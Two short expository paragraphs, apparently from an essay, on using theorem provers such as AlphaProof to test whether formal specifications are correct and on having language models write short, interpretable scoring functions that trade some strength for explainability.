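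As proofs get easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the statement being proved, and a prover can help check that too. During training, AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. The canal engineers could ask such a system to derive a contradiction from their assumptions. If it succeeded, they would know their theorem was worthless. They could also ask it to prove simple facts that should follow from a correct description of the lock. Neither test would show that the statement captured everything they wanted, but both would catch mistakes that are easy to overlook in a page of formal code.

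Engineers could ask language models to write scoring functions for unfinished positions and partial plans, with a strict length limit and named terms like Stockfish's, then measure how much each limit reduces strength. A loss comparable to 90 Elo might be acceptable in a system that schedules ambulances, where somebody may have to explain a decision. This approach wouldn't help with advice about a neighbour's barking dog, because nobody can yet say what the named terms should be.
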